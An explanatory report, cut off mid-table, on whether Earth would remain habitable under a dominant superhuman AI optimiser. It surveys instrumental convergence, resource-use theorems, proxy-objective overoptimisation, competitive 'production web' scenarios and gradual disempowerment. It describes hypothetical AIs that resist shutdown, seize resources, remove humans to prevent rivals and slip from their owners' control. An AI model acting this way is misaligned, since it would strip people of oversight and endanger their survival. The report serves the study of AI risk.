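# Would Earth Stay Habitable for Humans Under a Dominant Superhuman Optimiser?

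## The question and the terms it needs

This report asks whether Earth would stay habitable for humans under a dominant superhuman optimiser, meaning a non-human system far more capable than people that has taken over the running of the world. The question belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause harm and how to prevent it. It concerns the physical conditions that human life depends on: temperature, air, water, sunlight, food and land. People shape those conditions now, often badly, but they have to live with the results. The question assumes that such a system has already taken over. How likely people are to lose control, and how that might happen, are separate questions with a large literature.

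### What people need and machines do not

The human body keeps its core near 37 °C, in hot weather mainly by sweating, which cools it only if the sweat can evaporate. Physiologists therefore often measure dangerous heat by wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, gives the theoretical limit as about 35 °C wet-bulb, beyond which even a healthy adult at rest cannot survive for long. In some climate-chamber tests, core temperature starts to climb without levelling off at wet-bulb temperatures of only 30 to 31 °C. Robert Meade and colleagues at the University of Ottawa kept 12 volunteers at 42 °C and 57% humidity, roughly 34 °C wet-bulb. The volunteers' core temperatures rose throughout, and many could not finish the nine-hour test, according to Rizk in *New study validates lower limits of human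 heat tolerance*. Age and dry air lower the limit further, to about 22 °C wet-bulb for some older adults, according to estimates in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*. Shade, wind, exertion and drinking water also move the limit, so no single number is quite right.

Oxygen has a similar lower limit. Its pressure at sea level is about 21 kilopascals. At the highest permanent settlement on record, an abandoned Chilean mining village at 5,340 metres, it was 11.3 kilopascals, a little over half as much. *The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* (Martin, McKenna and Livina, 2016) takes that as the approximate limit for lasting human habitation. *Proposal for defining the severity of environmental hypoxia* reports that, among young Chinese men who moved to Tibet, chronic mountain sickness affected 2–3% at around 3,500 metres and more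 than 30% at 5,500 metres. A sudden fall in oxygen is far worse than a slow one. At about 8 kilopascals, an unprepared person has four or five minutes of useful consciousness.

Humans also have little margin for shortages of water and food. Tipton and Montgomery (2025) calculate in *The physiology of survival* that a resting person in mild air loses about half a litre of water a day through the skin and usually another half litre in the breath. A person at rest needs to drink at least about one litre a day, and Marino reports that people moving about in the heat need four litres or more. An adult burns 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories a day, an average of about 100 watts. Nearly all of that energy comes from plants, which need sunlight, fresh water and a tolerable growing season.

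In this report, a place is habitable if it has the temperature, air, water, light and food production that humans need to live without special shelter. Submarines and space stations keep people alive in uninhabitable surroundings.

Machines have different physical limits from humans. Ordinary computer chips run at 80 °C and need electricity and some way to shed heat, but not oxygen or harvests. Nor does a machine have to value oxygen or harvests for anyone else's sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that evolution would probably have given an intelligent alien some motives related to food, air and temperature, whereas an artificial mind need not care about them for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree".

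### Optimisers, goals and indifference

An optimiser is a system that picks actions by how well they advance some objective. A chess program is a simple example, since it compares moves by how much each improves its chances of winning. An optimiser need not have consciousness, feelings or ill will. Saying that it "wants" something need only mean that it picks actions likely to bring that thing about. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. Displacement, or takeover, is the point after which humans no longer have effective power over what happens on Earth. An optimiser is dominant once it holds that power.

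An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Economists represent final goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. For each available action, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the action with the largest total.

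Suppose an optimiser's utility function is U = V + wH, where H measures human survival, V measures everything else the optimiser pursues, and w is the weight on H. The optimiser is indifferent if w = 0, so that human survival counts neither for nor against an action. It cares slightly if w is positive but very small, enough for it to give up only a tiny share of its resources to keep humans alive. It is hostile if w is negative, but most of the debate does not assume hostility.

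An indifferent optimiser would not necessarily harm people. With w at zero, it would protect them for as long as they helped with V, and stop protecting them when they no longer did. It would have no reason to accept a worse result on V for their sake.

### Instrumental convergence and orthogonality

Most of the theory comes from two claims about the goals of capable machines. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal will not necessarily be harmless. According to the paper, sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

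In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) considers a chess-playing robot that can alter its own software. The robot has reason to improve its algorithms, because better algorithms would help it in every later game. But a careless alteration could change its goal so that its future self pursued something other than chess, so it also has reason to make its goal explicit and protect it. It has reason to make its preferences consistent too. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and a rival can exploit the inconsistency. The robot has reason to resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off. It also has reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work), because these help with almost any goal. The goal of playing chess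 gives it no reason to avoid hurting anyone in the process.

Bostrom named the idea instrumental convergence and worded it more carefully. The word "drive" suggests an inner urge, but an agent can pursue a useful goal without one, as people do when they file tax returns. Bostrom's thesis is that some intermediate goals raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

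Even a modest final goal can lead an optimiser to seek resources without limit. An optimiser that has to make 32 paperclips could finish the job and then keep acquiring equipment to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. The argument works only if the optimiser gives up nothing it values by checking and has nothing better to do. More generally, Bostrom notes that acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent with no easy way to gather them, and that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways he leaves open. The thesis also predicts only which instrumental goals an agent will pursue, not the particular steps it will take.

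The companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A superintelligence could have computing digits of pi, or counting the grains of sand on a beach, as its only final goal. Bostrom argues that the thesis can hold even if there are objective moral facts, because an agent may be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts or be moved by them. This is his reply to the objection that such a powerful mind would discover what is morally right and act on it. Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

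The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. It gives no probability that a machine people actually build and train will care only about pi, and it is equally compatible with a superintelligence that values human welfare.

The two theses alone don't establish anything about Earth's oceans or air. A conclusion about these also requires assuming that the optimiser has the power to do as it likes, that its final goals put little or no weight on human survival, and that using the planet is worth more to it than leaving it alone. Most of the disagreement is over these assumptions.

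### Four outcomes, and three events that need not coincide

After displacement, at least four outcomes are possible, though discussions often assume that everyone dies. Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes them in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of informal estimates from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. In the first, the optimiser preserves Earth, meaning that its industry does no catastrophic damage to the environment. In the second, it ruins the planet, perhaps even boiling the oceans, but keeps living people in shelters. In the third, it keeps humans only as digital copies, made by scanning their brains and running the result on computers. In the fourth, it keeps nobody, and humans are extinct.

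The distinctions matter because some outcomes require an optimiser to give up more than others. In Greenblatt's ordering, preserving Earth requires the most, sheltering people less, and storing copies of them the least. A motive strong enough to secure one outcome may be too weak to secure a more demanding one. Earth stays habitable only in the first case, so humans could survive even if Earth became uninhabitable. People also disagree about whether a digital copy counts as survival. Greenblatt counts a scan as death if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection, and as survival if the person agreed.

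Loss of control, mass death and extinction are also separate events. Machines could take effective power while killing almost no one. Mass death could come before any loss of control, for instance if a failed takeover attempt released a pandemic, or during a successful takeover, if killing people made success more likely. In either case the air and water might be as good afterwards as before. Extinction is a stricter condition than mass death, and writers draw the line in different places. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, group events that kill all humans with events that kill almost all. For Greenblatt, extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

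Greenblatt's numbers, which are guesses, illustrate the gap between the three. The Redwood Research notes put the chance of extinction at around 25% if AIs take over by acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average. This adds roughly another 25 percentage points, so the expected toll is about half of everyone alive. The largest part comes from industrial growth that destroys the conditions for life, which alone carries a 15% chance of extinction. The rest comes from the violence of the takeover and, less probably, from machines with a motive to kill. These estimates also define takeover more narrowly than displacement, because they leave out cases in which AIs acquire power through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour.

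In a reply on the forum LessWrong, John Clark Levin predicts either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, rather than such a spread of partial outcomes. He argues that humans would be unlikely to let industry expand over them without fighting back.

### Five positions and what divides them

The main answers to the question fall into five positions. The first is that an indifferent optimiser would use up the human habitat as a by-product, because its projects would need the same land, water, energy and materials. The second is that many competing machines, each pursuing a proxy objective (a measurable target that covers only part of what its designers value), could together degrade the habitat without any of them deciding to. The third is that machines are fairly likely to care slightly about humans, and that this would be enough for them to spare us. The fourth relies on trade and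 law, and expects machines to leave people their living conditions because they gain more from dealing with people than from fighting them. Shulman (2010) made an early argument of this type in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, where the likelihood of AI aggression depends on what an AI expects to gain from cooperation compared with conflict. The fifth is that the argument from instrumental convergence is too weak to support any of these predictions.

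They differ on four matters. The first is the physics of industrial expansion, meaning the growth of factories, power plants and machines that build more of themselves without human labour. This affects whether the habitat could be destroyed and how quickly. Two quantities govern the expansion. Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. Waste heat is the heat that nearly all used energy eventually becomes, measured in watts per square metre of Earth's surface.

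Whether slight care for humans would be enough for the optimiser to keep Earth habitable depends on how much it would have to give up to do so. That depends partly on its discount rate, the rate at which it values a later benefit less than the same benefit now, since sparing the planet would probably mean expanding more slowly. A patient optimiser could lose almost nothing by waiting, but an impatient one might count even a month's delay as a large loss.

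The behaviour of present AI systems offers some direct evidence about motives. Researchers can observe whether these systems gather resources or access that a task does not require, and how they treat people who are in the way. Humans' treatment of other species provides a different kind of evidence. Humans are the only species on Earth that came to dominate the habitats of all the others by out-thinking them, and their care for those species has ranged from none to a great deal.

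## The case that an indifferent optimiser would use up the human habitat

Perhaps the best-known answer is that Earth would become uninhabitable without anyone wanting it to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety, wrote in a line people still repeat that an AI could kill people without hating them, because they consist of "atoms which it can use for something else". In *But why would the AI kill us?*, his colleague Nate Soares (2023) developed the line into an argument that fits closely with Bostrom's work on instrumental goals.

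Soares's post covers only a truly indifferent AI, one that places no value on humanity or on sentient life in general, so that w, the weight on human survival, is exactly zero. He added a statement of this limit at the top after readers kept raising other cases. In the comments, he accepted that this argument alone does not show that people will probably die. That conclusion also requires the claim that a superintelligence is unlikely to care about people at all, which Soares believes but does not defend in the post.

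### From an open-ended goal to Earth's surface

The argument starts from goals with no natural stopping point, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call open-ended in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025). "Maximise pleasure" is open-ended because it has no limit in time or space, whereas "have fun tonight" is limited in both. An agent with an open-ended goal can nearly always use more matter and energy. Bostrom points out that, with mature technology, the agent could turn these into faster computers, backup systems or defences.

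He extends the point to an optimiser that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still gain from harvesting the rest of the cosmos, because it could use the surplus to work out better ways to arrange the planet and to build ever stronger defences. The harvest would also take little effort, because the optimiser would only need to build and launch one self-reproducing probe, whose descendants could do the rest.

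In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the resulting failure "infrastructure profusion". Katja Grace describes it in *Superintelligence 12*, her guide to the relevant chapter, as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure at human expense. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and consumes Earth to build computers to search for a proof.

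Soares argues that an indifferent agent would have reason to use Earth's resources even though Earth is a minute part of what a spacefaring machine could reach. The asteroids hold plenty of metal, and nearly all of the Sun's light misses every planet. But the agent doesn't have to choose between the Sun and Earth's living things, so it doesn't matter which holds more energy. It would take both if taking each one yielded more than it used up. People often leave small gains alone because their time is limited, but a machine that can build more machines is much less limited in this way.

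Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) estimate in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that Earth's living matter holds around 10⁸ joules per average square metre of land, about ten times what the same square metre receives from the Sun in a day. Over all the land on Earth, that comes to roughly 1.5 × 10²² joules, or some 25 years of humanity's present energy use. The Sun gives off the same amount in about 40 microseconds. This fuel would therefore be very useful to a young optimiser still confined to Earth, but would add almost nothing for one that had already captured the Sun's output. Soares argues that an optimiser would still have reason to burn it for speed, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and a small early gain in speed would mean reaching a few more of them in the end.

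People could die as a side effect of the optimiser gathering energy and materials. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze unless it left a gap for sunlight, and Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that it would not leave one. Heat from industry on the surface could instead make Earth too hot. An optimiser short of building material would also have a reason to dig up the ground, since about 12 million tonnes of rock and metal lie beneath each square metre of Earth's surface.

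### Horses, cows and forests

On Soares's reasoning, an optimiser that found people useful alive would trade with them only until it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. He points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that those that remain are here because some people enjoy having them around. Cows are still numerous partly because nobody can yet rearrange their contents into something more useful, and laboratory-grown meat may change that. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that happy, healthy and free people are almost never the most efficient way to get anything, so an AI that keeps people well has to care about them at least a little.

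The horses are good evidence that usefulness is a poor guarantee of survival. They are also some evidence for the other side, since the fairly mild fondness of a minority of people has been enough to keep millions of horses alive.

Other species would not inherit the planet either. Nature might recover from nuclear war or runaway warming, because sunlight, water and soil would still be there for whatever survived. An optimiser that had taken those resources would go on using them, so nature could not recover. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares tells a parable in which an AI burns the whole biosphere and then pulls the hydrogen out of the Sun to fuse it more efficiently. The exception would be an optimiser that cared somewhat about conservation but not about people, which could remove humanity and keep the forests.

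### The rival that people might build

Soares thinks competition for resources is already reason enough for an indifferent optimiser to remove people, but he gives another. People who have just built one superintelligence might build a second, which could seriously threaten the first even if people alone could not. Bostrom wrote more broadly in 2012 that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

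The optimiser could let people live and monitor them. Soares expects this to be harder than killing them, because the monitoring would have to catch every attempt to build a rival, even as clever people tried to evade it. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with keeping that person fed and warm, and that the guards could also run the human settlement. This weakens the argument that the optimiser would kill people to stop them building a rival, but an indifferent optimiser would still have no reason to provide food and warmth.

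The threat of humans building a rival would matter most early on, when the optimiser was weakest and people still had working chip factories. Preventing a rival would endanger people more than their habitat. The optimiser would have to remove people, or perhaps only their laboratories and power stations, but it wouldn't have to alter the oceans or the air. If this were its only motive, Earth could stay habitable even if no people survived.

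### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares expressed the argument about resources mathematically, partly to answer critics such as Frank Tipler, who had claimed resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone.

Their universe consists of n regions, each of which is in some state at each moment. At every time step the agent chooses an action for every region. It also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and what it allocates to a region determines what it can do there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The term covers technology as well as matter and energy, since a new tool also widens the choice of actions. The agent gives each region's final state a utility and adds these up:

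U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent follows whichever possible plan leads to the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there. Suppose people live in a region h, and the agent is indifferent to h.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a null action as one that produces no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions within one region that gives back all the resources it uses and produces something new at least once. One example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

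Their first theorem shows that if there is a cheap lunch in h, and it needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan exploits h. The second shows that every optimal plan exploits h if the resources gained there would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. The third covers an agent that cares about h to some extent. Let Δ be the largest difference that events in h can make to its total. Every optimal plan still interferes with h if the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ.

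A region the agent does not care about can survive if exploiting it would use more resources than it yields, or if the agent has no use for what it would gain. In the second case, the agent would still have no reason to spare the region, so the region's survival would depend on luck.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells that hold 0, 1 or X, where X stands for used-up matter. Burning a 0 or a 1 turns it into X permanently and yields one unit of energy. Changing a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, uses one unit. The agent counts the 1s in each region, multiplies the count by that region's weight and adds up the results.

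In one example, an agent acts on two regions of four cells each. Region A starts as 0000 and has a weight of 1. The human region, h, starts as 1011, a pattern that people like, and has a weight of 0. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves h alone, it has to burn two cells in A to change the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns all four cells in h, leaving that region as XXXX, it can change all four cells in A and score 4.

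Now let the agent care about h. The table gives its best plan at different weights.

| Weight on the 1s in h | What happens to h | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The agent burns all four cells | 4 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | It burns the 0 and one of the 1s | 3 + 2 × weight |
| Above 1 | It changes the 0, so h becomes 1111 | 1 + 4 × weight |

Leaving h unchanged is among the best plans only if the weight is exactly 1, and even then other plans are equally good. A small weight doesn't protect the region, and a large one leads the agent to improve it by its own standard. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that humans would be unlikely to get what they want from such an agent even if it valued the region they live in. But this part of the result depends on the agent valuing 1s rather than the pattern itself. An agent that gave enough weight to 1011, or to whatever people in h preferred,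 would leave the pattern alone.

The model's assumptions favour the agent in several ways. The agent acts in every region at every step, so work in h never delays work anywhere else. Only the final state counts, so it never has to hurry. It also knows what its actions will cause, including what any other agents will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could maximise expected utility exactly, and that their model cannot show when a system of limited ability would begin to behave like this. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven* expects similar results in many other toy models, but wants to know how much the outcome changes with the setting. The philosopher David Thorstad examines the work, along with other theorems, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

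The model probably understates the danger in one respect, because its regions are physically separate and the agent can damage h only by acting in h or withdrawing resources from it. On the real Earth, factories on one continent heat and pollute the air of all the others, so an optimiser might make the places where people live uninhabitable without ever operating there.

### An objective that leaves something out

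In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described how this kind of damage can arise. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he argued, it will often set the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the solution may be very bad for them. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* concedes that extremes are likely when a system pushes some variable as high or as low as it will go, but notes that a system that needs only an ordinary value might behave differently. As the title suggests, though, a system that tries to make sure it hits an ordinary target may also be optimising dangerously.

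Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of Russell's remark. They represent the world as a list of L attributes, each of which increases people's utility. Because resources are limited, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. People give a robot a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others, and the robot increases the proxy as far as it can.

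If the world eventually settles into a fixed state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts towards the proxy. This would improve the proxy, so the robot would make the change, and the state would not be fixed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers' utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The system optimises a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and that none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, the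 values could pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which raises the total to 20. But the system continues until they reach about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than the start. People could therefore infer very little about the final outcome from good early results.

The floor at zero limits the damage in that example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit and the robot eventually pushes people's utility below any given level. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, so a surplus of one attribute cannot make up for an ever-growing shortage of another. At least one ignored attribute must also be able to fall far enough to bring utility below that level.

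The theorem can fail if people accept substitutes. If they would always give up one unit of clean air for one more unit of entertainment, and the exchange always used the same resources, the robot could keep trading air for entertainment forever without making anyone worse off. But no amount of entertainment makes up for a lack of oxygen, and people would die long before the oxygen ran out. The conditions on people's preferences therefore fit the human habitat well. It is only an assumption of the model that an optimiser's projects would compete with people for air, water or land. Whether they would is a question about physics and engineering.

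As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, this argument for catastrophe does not rely on instrumental convergence. The robot doesn't have to seek power or try to preserve itself. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have to assume that it has enough power from the start to carry out its optimisation to the end.

Even an objective that leaves nothing out can go wrong if it puts a small value on a mere means, as a theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows. In the theorem's example, an agent can reach a final goal worth a reward of M, but pursuing it commits the agent to a very long wait in an ordinary state. If the proxy objective wrongly gives the agent M/20 for staying at an instrumental goal and is correct everywhere else, the agent does best under the proxy by staying there forever and never pursuing the final goal. The result covers only this carefully chosen example, with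 rare changes of state and a large M, but it suggests how designers who slightly rewarded an AI for gathering resources could end up with one that gathers them for their own sake, even though its objective included human welfare.

### What the conclusion depends on

The case depends heavily on open-ended goals. If region A in the Bit Universe had started as 1111, the agent would have had no use for the energy in h. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real superintelligence would often be in that position. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* they compare a person's desire for oxygen, which is easy to satisfy, with the desire to make the world better, which isn't. Someone who has both will never be fully satisfied. By the same logic, an AI with thousands of easily satisfied preferences and one open-ended preference would use all the remaining resources for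 the open-ended one.

Designers might try to build an AI that makes only a limited effort. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a planner which pushes the world in some direction seems to be simpler and more stable than one which pushes a little and then stops. They draw this lesson from past research, but it is far from proven. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* is more hopeful about giving AI systems the inexpensive things they appear to want, but its proposal is for systems that people can still control. The essay concedes that AIs with such wants may well take over anyway once they are vastly more powerful than humanity.

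The claim that one small insatiable preference is enough to make an optimiser use up Earth assumes that tiny preferences decide what happens to resources the agent doesn't otherwise need. By the same reasoning, a tiny preference for sparing people could lead the optimiser to leave Earth habitable, if it valued what it would gain from Earth even less.

An impatient agent can still have reason to keep expanding. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate and so places almost no present value on resources from distant galaxies. The agent discounts the resources it will later use to launch the next probe by the same factor, so expansion remains worthwhile. However, a very impatient agent might never invest in the technology.

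The assumption of shared resources is easy to accept for machines that start out on Earth, because they would need the same land as people and their waste would enter the same air and water. It would be weaker for an optimiser that moved its industry into space early on, at least until that industry began to block sunlight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that overoptimisation disappears if the robot keeps all the attributes its proxy ignores exactly as they were, because the proxy then rises only when people's utility rises too. But someone would have to make the robot protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, since an optimiser that gives no weight to people has no motive to protect them.

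If the optimiser gives any weight to humans, Soares's argument no longer applies as it stands. The outcome then depends on the size of that weight compared with the gain from using up the human habitat, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under Soares's post that this gain is so small that even a tiny preference either way would outweigh it. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he does not count as survival. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* he and Yudkowsky compare such an AI to conservationists who would happily edit child-killing mosquitoes out of nature. The AI might likewise keep a version of humanity that it had altered to suit its taste.

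An optimiser with zero weight on humans could still have practical reasons to keep them. Another commenter pointed out that Soares's definition of indifference leaves room for trade, scientific interest and uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond. Soares had already argued that a capable enough AI could build better trading partners than humans. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, too, the agent cooperates with people only while it gains more from cooperation than from force.

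The remaining premise is that nothing outside the optimiser would constrain it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can benefit from an imperfect robot if they can revise its objective at regular intervals. People would set the robot to optimise the attributes they currently care about most, watch what happened and then choose again. This works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with their ability to change its objective. After displacement, people could no longer revise the objective, so any constraint would have to come from elsewhere.

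A commenter on Soares's post objected that he writes as if a single AI would be in charge of the world, which the commenter thought unlikely. Another commenter replied that several AIs could agree on how to divide up the universe, including the biosphere, and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

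## The case that competition among machines would degrade the habitat without anyone deciding to

Some writers think Earth could become uninhabitable without any single machine being in charge. They argue that competition acts as the optimiser, because the firms or machines that are fastest at increasing a proxy objective, such as output, end up with most of the resources.

### The production web

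The best-known version is a story in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, several companies sell a program that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends better decisions, and managers find that it can run their staff. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms make deals faster, and increasingly with one another. They include materials, property, construction and utility companies, along with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can run without outside input. Within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

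Each firm's objective is roughly to maximise production in its own industry. Few people object at first, because goods are cheap and plentiful. The firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and this leaves regulators without a paper trail. The courts can't do much either, since antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to keep people content. Because machines don't need farmland, drinking water or the oxygen in the air, these gradually run down until nobody can live.

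Critch retells the story with changes, and it ends the same way each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the outcome hardly depends on who carries out which step. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even though different people lead at different times and someone who wanders off has to catch up. Shutting down one company, or giving one AI better goals, might therefore change very little.

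In the fastest version, the traders are programs that hold money and make contracts on their own. By the end of the first year their projects are giving away 100,000 houses a day, and hardly anyone wants to stop them. Three of them then begin covering Earth's surface with factories that build more factories. They divide the planet into sectors to avoid a conflict, and each fortifies its own sector against the other two, but the humans still die.

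The early steps are easy to believe, since firms already automate to keep up with their rivals. The last step is much less well supported, because Critch names no process that would use up the oxygen and doesn't estimate how long it would take. A commenter who admired the post also noticed that almost all the stories assume firms quickly make whatever change is most efficient. In practice, large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers can turn against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 essay in which Critch nevertheless gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that ends in extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three.

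Christiano objected that a fully automated firm that still served its shareholders would use part of its output to keep them alive. The machines must therefore stop serving their owners at some point in the story, and he could not see where. Critch replied that the owners would give up control gradually. Meetings at which the board corrects its automated chief executive slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them. Rival boards do the same, though all would prefer to keep the meetings. Christiano regards a machine that drifts from what its owners want whenever they stop checking as plainly badly designed. If he is right, competition matters mainly because it pushes people to rely on such machines.

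### Why institutions might stop protecting people

Critch's story depends on governments failing. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason they might, even if no AI seeks power. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mainly because these institutions can't run without people. Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and the need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers has given states reason to build schools and extend political rights.

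If machines did all this work better, institutions would no longer need people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Because these states depend less on taxing their citizens, they can give them less attention. A state that lived on the profits of AI could ignore its citizens even more, because it could also automate its police and army and would then have less to fear from a revolt.

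They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, but their share of the economy shrinks and most activity serves other ends. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Machines that use land, energy and raw materials more efficiently outbid people for them, and suppliers stop maintaining the infrastructure that only humans rely on. Food could become unaffordable even while entertainment was almost free. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to people who can't afford to live, and suggests that much of the remedy will come late, through managing how AI enters society and ensuring people's needs are met.

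The state could meet those needs by taxing the machines and paying everyone an income. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens would then depend on the state for everything, while the state would no longer depend on them. Owning shares in the machines may not help for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

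Oil states are better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would go hungry. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous subsidies but little say in government. But their rulers are human and need the same air and water as everyone else. Retired people also fit the theory poorly, because they do little paid work and rich countries still spend heavily on them. They do, however, vote and have relatives who work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give institutions more time to adapt.

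Hunger caused by high prices would also leave the land and air unchanged, so the argument applies to the habitat only if laws on pollution and land use lapse along with the other protections. That seems plausible, since the damage would do machines little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues say little about the physical environment.

### Machines that reshape their surroundings

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make the much stronger claim that any population of machines able to maintain itself will change over the long run until it makes Earth uninhabitable, whatever aims it started with. Their theory is called substrate needs convergence (a substrate is the material something is made of). *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short statement of the theory, says that building such machines in a form compatible with biological life is impossible in principle.

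Ellen describes the mechanism in *The Control Problem*. Machine parts wear out, so machines that no longer rely on people must make their own replacements, which takes mines, chemical plants and chip factories. The parts and programs vary because the machines learn, repair and upgrade themselves. Every variant has side effects on its surroundings, and some of these happen to help it survive or spread. Those variants become more common and their effects build up, although no machine has planned it. Hardware needs different conditions from human bodies, so the surroundings drift out of the range people can survive. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

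Will Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, divides the argument into nine steps. Petillo tries to show only that the theory is plausible, and some steps are better supported than others.

| Step | Support in Petillo's summary |
|---|---|
| 1. No system can fully sense, model and act on its surroundings | Argued: sensors are noisy and models simplify |
| 2. Machinery that changes itself has effects it cannot foresee | Argued on the same grounds |
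| 3. Some of these effects lead parts of it to favour growth more than it intended | Argued by analogy with cancer and with a parasite that alters its host's behaviour |
| 4. Selection favours those parts | Petillo calls this uncontroversial, given step 3 |
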